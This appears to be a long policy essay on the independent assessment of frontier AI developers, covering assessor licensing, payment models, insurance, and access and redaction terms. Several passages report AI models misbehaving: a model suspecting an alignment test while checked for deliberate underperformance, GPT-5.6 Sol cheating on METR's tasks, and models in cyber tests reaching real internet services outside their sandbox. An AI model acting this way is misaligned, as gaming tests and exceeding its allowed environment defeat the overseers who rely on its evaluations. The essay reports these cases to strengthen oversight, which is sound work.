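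The FRONTIER Act has some protection against this. Small specialists could work as subcontractors to an IVO, and the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and the barriers to new ones. But the reports alone wouldn't bring in new IVOs. Narrow licenses with fixed expiry dates would probably do more, because established firms would regularly have to show that their methods were still among the best.

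I think the weakness of the licensing office is the more serious objection.

The FRONTIER Act creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions. The Commerce Secretary would fill the post without the Senate approval that the department's other under secretaries need. An earlier draft gave the licensing work to the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year for three years and the power to pay technical experts above the usual government scale. The bill as introduced includes neither the funding nor the pay authority, and it lets the office charge developers fees only to cover the cost of registering them.

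For comparison, the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) puts the California agency's expected spending on a 2025 version of the bill at $5 million to $10 million a year. The money would cover enrolling auditors and taking complaints, which is far easier than judging whether a plan for testing frontier models is sound. An office that can't judge such plans would make weak assessors look official. Congress could restore the money and hiring powers. It could also leave quality control and checks for conflicts of interest to the established accreditation bodies, so the government's few experts could concentrate on methods.

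### Anthropic's draft bill

Another response to a weak office is to do without licenses. Anthropic took this approach in a draft federal bill that Politico published on October 16, 2026. Anthropic had been quietly pitching the bill to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. The evaluators would certify their own qualifications, and Commerce could never set standards for them.

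That is less than California requires of its registered auditors, who must follow the state's independence rules and can lose their registration for breaking them. The draft would also override some state laws on third-party evaluation, so states might not be able to fill the gap for frontier developers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

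The draft is also a step back from Anthropic's position in June, when its policy framework proposed publishing standards for evaluators and "exploring a licensing system" for them. After the criticism, the company promised to reword the text on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

Without a test of competence, a developer could hire an evaluator that had never found a serious flaw in a model and wouldn't know how to look for one. There is still a reasonable case for the draft's approach. Evaluators could start work without waiting for an office to write rules, and small newcomers would face few barriers. A government that controls licenses can also misuse them, for instance by refusing one to an assessor whose findings embarrass a favored company. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of being a target of the executive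 branch. But a law can limit such misuse by requiring published criteria and written reasons, and by letting rejected applicants go to court.

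## Deciding who picks and pays the assessor

A license shows that an assessor can find a serious flaw in a developer's safeguards. Whether the assessor then reports the flaw depends partly on who chose it, who pays it and who decides whether to hire it again. Under the developer-pays model, the developer does all three. Financial auditors, credit rating agencies and most product certifiers are also hired and paid by the companies they judge.

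### When a lenient report pays

An assessor who finds something bad can report it or soften it. Softening it protects the client's future business, but somebody may find out. If money were the only consideration, leniency would pay when

r × F > d × L

where F is the value of the client's future business, r is how far a harsh report lowers the chance of keeping that business, d is the chance of getting caught after a lenient report, and L is the loss if that happens.

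Suppose a client's future business is worth $20 million to its assessor, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. A lenient report is then worth 0.4 × $20 million, or $8 million, to the assessor. If getting caught would cost the assessor $50 million in lost clients, penalties and damages, leniency loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 8/50, or 16%.

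Now suppose a public office picks the assessor for a fixed term, and the developer has no say in who gets the next contract. A harsh report no longer affects renewal, so r is zero and the $8 million incentive disappears. The developer can still pay the assessor, as long as it can't stop paying one it dislikes.

The $50 million loss in the example is a generous assumption, because real assessors are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR, one of the best-known nonprofit evaluators, has 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has 15 to 20. An assessor with $10 million to lose would profit from dishonesty unless its chance of being caught was at least 80%. If it had less than $8 million to lose, even certain detection wouldn't deter it. Bigger fines can't solve this problem, so a lawmaker has to reduce the temptation to be dishonest.

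Few assessors would consciously do this calculation, and many would report the flaw whatever the consequences for them. But Brundage and colleagues warn that bias towards a client can be unconscious. Evaluators also depend on developers for access, so even an assessor funded entirely by charitable grants risks losing that access if it writes a harsh report. Changing who pays won't help much if the developer can still shut the assessor out.

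California's SB 813 and the federal FRONTIER Act forbid fees tied to results but let the developer choose its assessor. A developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a pass, but it can respond to a harsh report by hiring a different assessor the following year.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the company being assessed picks and pays the assessor comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the plant's air and water. Similar rules would seem reasonable in an AI bill. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and each team had to renew its certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state regulator could strike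 off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, got a new arrangement with four parts:

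- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

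The other plants went on hiring and paying their own auditors, who falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust, auditors reported that 93% of plants complied, but back-checks found 59% over the limit. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Of their soot and dust readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

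Under the new arrangement, false passes fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants that hadn't hired them, so better auditors don't explain the drop.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants with the new arrangement was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest reports led plants to pollute less when they expected a penalty to follow, and the regulator was much harsher with the worst polluters. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of its actions against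 plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants just above it.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new arrangement cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They can't say how much each of the four parts contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but it began at the same time for every plant in the new arrangement. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor with higher pay and no back-checks could simply keep the extra money, and an auditor assigned at random for too low a fee couldn't afford to do the work.

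Tying assessors' pay to accuracy would be harder in frontier AI than it was in Gujarat. There, a second team could put the same instrument into the same chimney two weeks later and expect a similar number, whereas two competent AI assessors could examine the same safeguards and honestly disagree. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, which made random assignment easy. Duflo and colleagues expect auditors in a concentrated market to care more about their reputations, but add that recent American history shows concern for reputation isn't enough without oversight.

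The old system's failure probably carries over to AI better than the size of the improvement does. Gujarat already had qualified auditors, recertification, rotation of firms and the threat of decertification, but auditors still issued false passes on a large scale while plants picked and paid them. Several AI bills rely on similar safeguards.

### Credit ratings and car inspections

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The big American agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's, which created a natural experiment. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds while only Moody's was charging issuers.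 Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

Later research, which Duflo and colleagues cite, supports the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the simple condition above would predict. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, the bundles of loans at the center of the 2008 crisis. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these products more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had expertise that it didn't fully use in its official ratings.

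Credit rating resembles frontier AI assessment more closely than pollution auditing does. A few firms dominate the industry, they make expert forecasts instead of reading instruments, and their mistakes can take years to appear. But bonds default often enough for researchers to compare the agencies' track records. An AI assessor might be lenient about catastrophic risks for a decade, and no one could prove it from outcomes.

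Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Limits on the price of a test left stations less room to compete in ways other than leniency. Areas with many stations might differ from areas with few in ways the data missed, but the loss of failed customers suggests that stations passed more cars to keep business.

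Of the three cases, car inspection is the least similar to AI certification. A station has thousands of customers, no single one matters much, and hardly anyone outside reads its results. A frontier developer that replaced its assessor after a bad report would probably make the news. Still, the study gives reason to doubt the popular idea in AI policy that more assessors will mean better assessment. If developers choose their assessors, each new licensed firm gives them another place to go after a harsh report, which adds to the pressure on assessors to be lenient. New firms add capacity without adding to that pressure if a public office chooses.

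### Enron's auditor

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for other work, including consulting. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep this risky client. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Soon afterwards, following complaints from Enron, Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron matters. Bass was an accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods.

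Koivula and Tlaie reasonably conclude that financial dependence undermines oversight, but Andersen as a whole barely depended on Enron. Enron supplied well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, and a scandal could destroy the firm. By the simple condition, Andersen should have been strict. But Enron was a large part of the business of the Houston partners who ran its account. An AI assessor with many clients could have the same problem if one team's bonuses and promotions depend on keeping one developer happy.

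In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after staff destroyed Enron documents, and by the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, little was left of the firm. The prospect of losing the firm didn't deter the partners, presumably because they didn't expect to get caught.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years. It had a committee of independent board members, instead of the company's managers, hire and pay the auditor, and set a waiting period before an auditor's staff could take certain senior jobs at the client. It also created a nonprofit board to oversee the profession, with the power to investigate and fine auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the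 Securities and Exchange Commission wanted Congress to also make companies change audit firms regularly, but it didn't.

The consulting ban would be easy to copy for AI, and the simple condition shows why it helps. Suppose the assessor in the invented example also sold its client $30 million of advice on safety testing, and would lose that work along with the audit. The temptation would rise from $8 million to $20 million, and the necessary chance of detection from 16% to 40%. However, developers often want advice from the few people who can assess frontier models, so the ban would deprive some assessment firms of useful income.

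Changing the lead partner brings in someone with fewer friendships at the company, but the new partner's firm still wants to keep the client. Koivula and Tlaie want the whole assessing firm to rotate after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the United Kingdom must. An assessor in its last permitted year has no renewal to lose, but it may hope to return later or to win work from other developers who prefer a gentle report. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors clearly wasn't enough. Each new firm also has to learn the company from the beginning.

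### Taking the choice away from the developer

Brundage and colleagues want urgent research into other payment models but don't recommend one, because there is so little evidence. Here are the main candidates.

| Arrangement | Who picks the assessor | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays, with independence rules | Developer | Lost consulting income; learning time when firms rotate | The developer can still replace a strict assessor |
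| Random assignment | A lottery run by a public office | Somebody must set fair fees; new assessors must learn the company | There may be too few qualified assessors to choose between |
| Pooled fund or levy | The fund | A small charge on every developer | The industry may control the fund or stop paying into it |
| Government payer | A public agency | Public money, or fees from developers | Budget cuts and political pressure |
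| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which the developer picks | Premiums, and capital to pay claims | The insurer can't lose more than it has |

A lottery needs enough qualified assessors to draw from. If only three firms can test for biological risks, and one has a conflict of interest and another is fully booked, there is only one left to pick. A lottery can also send the most advanced developer to the weakest assessor. The public office could avoid this by matching each developer with a suitable firm, but it would then need to publish its reasons, because discretion invites lobbying. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year, so that the auditor doesn't spend most of its time learning the client's books. Assessing frontier AI is surely complex enough to justify longer assignments too.

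Koivula and Tlaie offer the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. Top AI companies would each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is $10 million to $50 million per company on the 2025 figures they use. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and charities could add money. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid antitrust trouble when competitors pool their resources.

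The plan would raise plenty of money, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most demanding levels of assessment would cost several million dollars a year per company. The bigger worry is who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should bring in the founding members and provide the first money. A single developer couldn't then punish its assessor, but the developers as a group could still prefer assessors who cause less trouble, and an unhappy company could leave. A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving, and giving the money to a body whose board the developers don't appoint would remove most of their remaining influence over assessors.

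If the government pays the assessor, developers have no financial hold over it, but the assessor then depends on the government, which may want the models for its own armed forces or may cut the assessor's budget. Funding assessment directly from a levy would be safer than relying on an annual vote on public spending.

### What the government should pay for

A government that pays assessors also has to decide what to pay them for. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use a mathematical model to argue that rewarding assessors for every unsafe company they catch would fail.

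In the model, each private regulator first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. A regulator that invests has a reasonable chance of catching an unsafe company (60% in the main examples), and one that doesn't catches nobody. AI companies see how much effort the regulator is making and then decide whether to do safety work. Skipping it makes a company faster, so many will skip it if they don't expect to get caught. The government can't directly see which regulators are good. Paying them all the same amount therefore gives them no added reason to invest, because those that don't invest get the money too and have lower costs.

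Bova and colleagues call the reward for catching unsafe companies a bounty. When it is added, a regulator invests at first, and the companies respond by behaving safely. The regulator then has no one to catch and earns no bounties, so it stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. In the long run, almost no regulator invests, and the companies are about as reckless as they would be without the scheme.

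Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant" payments instead. The government pays every regulator but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. A good regulator whose clients all behave now keeps its full payment, which makes sense because its presence is the reason they behave. The payment g is large enough when

g > (π_lazy − π_good) / (1 − p²)

π_lazy and π_good are the profits that a lazy and a good regulator would make without the payment, and p is the chance that a lazy regulator catches an unsafe company. If good work costs $1 million more than lazy work and lazy regulators catch nothing, the payment must exceed $1 million. If lazy regulators catch half of unsafe companies, the payment must exceed about $1.33 million, because lazy regulators then keep the money more often.

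Vigilant payments work imperfectly even in the model. Some regulators still don't invest, though many do, and if the payment is too generous, regulators slow down companies whose products carry little risk. The model also assumes 50 regulators and 50 companies that learn by copying whoever is doing well. Frontier developers are large companies, and Bova and colleagues concede that large companies may plan ahead instead of copying their peers.

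The biggest assumption is that the government can spot the misses. If lazy regulators catch nothing, a government that notices half of the misses would have to pay about twice as much to get the same effect, and one that notices a fifth would have to pay five times as much. Vigilant payments therefore depend on the government repeating some of the assessors' work, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. Gujarat's accuracy bonus was similar in principle, since an auditor earned it for a correct reading whether or not the plant was over the limit.

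For a handful of frontier developers, lawmakers could combine the better parts of these ideas. A compulsory levy would fund the assessments. A public office would match each developer with a licensed assessor for perhaps three years, give the developer no influence over the next appointment, and withhold part of the fee until someone had checked the work. No country has tried this combination on AI. It would cost little compared with what developers spend on training models, but they would probably fight it harder than they have fought audits by firms they choose themselves.

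### Insurers with their own money at stake

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes compulsory liability insurance in a July 2026 essay in AI Frontiers. The idea is to give the assessor's job to an insurer, who loses money when the assessment is wrong. The insurer would examine the developer, or pay specialists to do it, and then set a premium. It could refuse to continue the cover until the developer fixed a problem. A big change, such as a new training run or the release of a model's weights, would trigger a new examination.

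An insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates the risk, and loses the client to a competitor if it overestimates it. The developer would still choose its insurer, but shopping for a lenient one would do less harm because that insurer would have to pay the resulting claims. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, neither of which would require it to judge a model's safety.

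Weil points out that Underwriters Laboratories earned its authority while it still answered to fire insurers. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn. But people harmed by an AI model may never have bought anything from its developer.

The incentive works only up to the amount the insurer can lose. Imagine a developer with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $2 billion in capital can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $2 million a year. It has little reason to spend heavily on examining this risk or to charge much for covering it. Weil accepts that for such extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and would therefore make insurers disclose their risk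 assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the extreme risks. Weil also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share if any one of them causes a catastrophe, as the owners of American nuclear reactors must.

Catastrophe bonds could put more money at stake. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which investors put money into a separate fund and the developer pays them regular interest. The investors can lose their money if a defined AI catastrophe happens. A regulator could require a developer to issue a minimum amount of these bonds as a condition of its license. The money would already be in the fund if a catastrophe happened, but somebody would have to define the catastrophe in advance, and raising $1 trillion would still be hard.

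Getting ordinary insurers to take part may also be difficult. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers excluding AI risks from their policies and a lack of data on the frequency and size of losses. It recommends first creating a national database of AI incidents, and preparing a federal backstop for losses that private insurers can't absorb.

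Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more hopeful about insurance for catastrophic risks, under certain conditions. Insurance can make a client more careless, because someone else will pay for the damage. Trout argues that it can still reduce harm overall if the client already had weak reasons to be careful. Frontier developers have weak reasons because they are racing for market share and couldn't pay for a large enough disaster anyway. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company didn't fund the paper.

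Insurers can also be good at estimating the risk of rare events when they take them seriously. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of nuclear power in the 1970s. Insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one every 20,000 years.

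Trout would limit compulsory insurance to catastrophes and ban "pure captives", insurers that a company owns to insure itself. Google and Microsoft already use them. Under a badly written law, a rich developer could satisfy the requirement with a captive, and the assessor would be working for the developer's subsidiary. Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the developers would own together. Because each member would help pay for the others' disasters, it would have a reason to insist that they be careful. But the members would also share an interest in keeping the standards cheap to meet, and with so few members, a couple of large developers could dominate the board.

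Insurance works here only if the developer is legally responsible for the harm, because otherwise the insurer has nothing to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the state's draft, where they argue against the idea that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause. A law that required insurance but also gave developers generous protection from lawsuits would largely defeat its own purpose.

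Liability can also give insurers a reason to hide findings. Trout reports that after some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that had been attacked. A written account of the company's mistakes might have become evidence of negligence. An AI assessor who works for an insurer could face the same pressure to leave a serious flaw out of the written report. The law would need to require the assessor to report such flaws directly to the government, whatever the insurer's lawyers advise.

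## Giving the assessor access and freedom to publish

A developer that can't choose or dismiss its assessor may still decide what the assessor sees and publishes. In most recent assessments of frontier models, a contract set these terms, and the developer had more influence over it than the assessor did. The terms improved noticeably during 2026, but they still leave developers several ways to keep bad news private.

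### What each kind of access can confirm

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer with the weak safety framework, claims that its next model can't help amateurs make biological weapons, that outsiders can't steal it, and that a committee weighed the risks before release. An assessor would need different evidence for each claim.

| What the assessor sees | What it can help confirm | What it leaves open |
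|---|---|---|
| The model before release | That the product behaves as claimed | Whether Larkfield changes it later |
| A version without safeguards | What a thief, or a user who beat the filters, could do with it | How well the filters work |
| Internal test results | That Larkfield ran the tests it promised and reported them accurately | Whether they were the right tests |
| Security records | Who can copy the model, and which break-ins Larkfield knows about | Break-ins that nobody noticed |
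| Decision logs | Who approved the release, and what they knew | What people said outside the meeting |
| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written procedures | Anything staff don't know or won't mention |

Access before release can still come too late. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, was available internally for at least six weeks before the company announced it. An assessor that gets such a model a few days before launch can still warn the public, but any warning about internal use will come weeks after that use began.

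Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and assessors have good reason to ask for that text. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. Apollo gave the model reason to think that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples. An assessor who saw only the answers would have been too confident that the model would not deliberately underperform.

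Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic acknowledged that METR's questions had exposed internal miscommunications about whether training might teach its models to hide harmful aims in their written reasoning.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

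The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already seen an assessor rely on the company's own account. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The final order, in 2012, required Facebook to run a privacy program and hire an independent assessor to report on it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PwC, one of the world's largest accounting firms.

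In its report for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on up to 87 million users from a researcher who had collected it through a quiz app. Facebook had known since December 2015, ten months into the period PwC assessed, that the researcher had passed on data.

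PwC did run tests, but it started from management's assertions about the privacy program and the controls Facebook had listed. Suppose one control is a rule that app developers mustn't sell users' data. An assessor can confirm that the rule exists, that every developer agrees to it and that a manager reviews it each year, without finding out what any developer did with the data. The public couldn't easily spot this weakness, because the copies of PwC's reports it eventually saw were heavily redacted.

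In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The FTC now approves the assessor, who must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and must not rely primarily on what management asserts. Facebook must not mislead the assessor. In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found gaps in the privacy program that posed substantial risks to the public. Facebook was still paying the assessor, so payment doesn't explain the change. The new rules on evidence probably explain part of it, although the FTC's closer supervision and the switch to a new assessor may have mattered too.

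An assessor who reads an AI developer's safety report and judges whether its argument is coherent is in a position like PwC's. This can be useful, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) points out that such documents describe how safeguards are designed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

### Protecting secrets without hiding the findings

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends secrecy on both security and commercial grounds. The commercial grounds are easier to abuse because a company can call almost any embarrassing fact commercially sensitive, whereas instructions for bypassing a filter help attackers no matter who publishes them.

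One way to protect both kinds of secret is to show them to fewer people. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Two cleared assessors could read Larkfield's security logs on a Larkfield computer and give their colleagues only the conclusions, but the colleagues couldn't check those conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarize material that is too sensitive to share. Somebody would still have to trust the summary, which would be a particular problem if Larkfield's own model wrote it.

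Assessors also limit what their staff know. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating the model see its output. Its new employees practice deflecting awkward questions in mock conversations.

Such precautions are necessary because attackers target assessors too. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A small nonprofit probably can't match a frontier developer's defenses, so it makes sense to keep a model's weights on the developer's premises.

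Testing models without safeguards requires particular care. In July 2026, during cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute, models from OpenAI and another developer used real internet services outside the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters to measure what the model could really do, and had left internet access on. In separate tests by Irregular, a security firm, a faulty setup let an OpenAI model break into a real website. OpenAI (2026) responded by reviewing how it agrees with outside testers on rules for isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. A developer can fairly insist on such rules before it hands over a model without safeguards, but it shouldn't use them as a reason to hand over only the version with safeguards.

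Redaction is harder to judge from outside because readers can't see what was removed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) reports that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers move faster. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Readers can't examine much of the evidence that led METR to an estimate near two.

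METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An assessor who has read the full text can also tell readers whether the redactions were justified. In its review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria.

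Protecting confidential information becomes obstruction when it keeps the reasons for a finding from everyone who could act on it. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. If Larkfield refused to let even a cleared official read a passage, or to let the assessor disclose that the passage existed, it would be hard to believe that the company was only protecting trade secrets. The same would be true if it deleted a conclusion when it could have deleted a technical detail instead.

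A rule about redactions also doesn't cover evidence that a company never put in its report. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on non-public evidence, and METR (2026) didn't assess in its updated review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

Some people in the field think confidential assessment is the wrong priority. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "auditing" safety is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. If the evidence stays private, outside researchers can't develop those methods, and the public has to rely on the opaque judgment of a few people. This is a strong argument for publishing how developers test their models and what they find. It is a weaker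 argument for publishing details that would help someone build a weapon, because scientific debate doesn't require everyone to see them.

### What assessors got in 2025 and 2026

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said it had given early versions of its o3 model, as well as the final launch candidates, to outside assessors including METR, Apollo and the British and American government institutes. OpenAI also gave cybersecurity and biology testers versions of GPT-5 with and without safety measures, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

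That post also included terms from OpenAI's contracts with assessors. Under one of them, an assessor had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything based on its work. OpenAI's confidential information included the terms of the agreement and the outputs of any unreleased model. If an assessor found something alarming in a model that OpenAI then never released, the finding could stay secret, even if employees had used the model for months.

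The terms can vary a lot even for one assessor, as METR's assessments in 2026 show. In February and March it ran a pilot with four developers, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026). In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) commented on one of Anthropic's own safety arguments. The study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic followed in November.

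| METR's assessment | Time and access | Company's control over publication | Limit that METR or Lorica reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | One month; best internal models, their raw reasoning, and non-public information about monitoring | Couldn't veto the report, but could redact its own information or quit silently | Not designed to provide robust accountability |
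| GPT-5.6 Sol | Final model, a version without guardrails, raw reasoning, written answers | OpenAI had to approve the post | Couldn't check whether models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring |
| Anthropic's misalignment argument | Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact; it did neither | Relied solely on Anthropic's report |
| AI-assisted research at Anthropic | 11 weeks; internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information | No unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models |

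The GPT-5.6 Sol test shows how an assessor can end up relying on the company again. METR wanted to measure the length of software task the model could complete half the time. The model cheated so often that the answer was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither number, and concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals largely because of other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and the general trend in AI.

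METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR has also published unwelcome findings. In a review released in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating AI research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one so readers could see what had changed. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagreed with the company about whether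 those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The most generous terms so far date from October 2026, when Anthropic began giving METR "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

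Assessors' access should include a sufficient computing budget, as the UK AI Security Institute's work shows. In one of its cyber evaluations, a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the institute could report what the model achieved at that budget, but not the most it could do. A developer that gave an assessor access to every model but only a small computing budget would make its models look less capable, and so safer, than they are.

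### What the developers recommend

The Frontier Model Forum's report of August 2025 and OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 are the clearest statements of what developers think outside assessment should involve. The forum is more cautious than OpenAI. It wants assessors to prove that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any, and developers to provide "only the minimum information necessary". It also lets the developer decide the timing and depth of an assessment, and use its own employees for open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original tests.

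OpenAI's playbook is more concrete about the quality of the work. A report should identify the claim under test, the exact model and safeguards, the tools the model could use and the budget. It should also explain how the assessor checked for cheating, refusals, faulty questions and deliberate underperformance. OpenAI advises assessors on how to get the best performance from its models, and says that METR and Apollo have been able to read its models' reasoning since GPT-5. An assessor who followed the playbook would produce a much more informative report than most.

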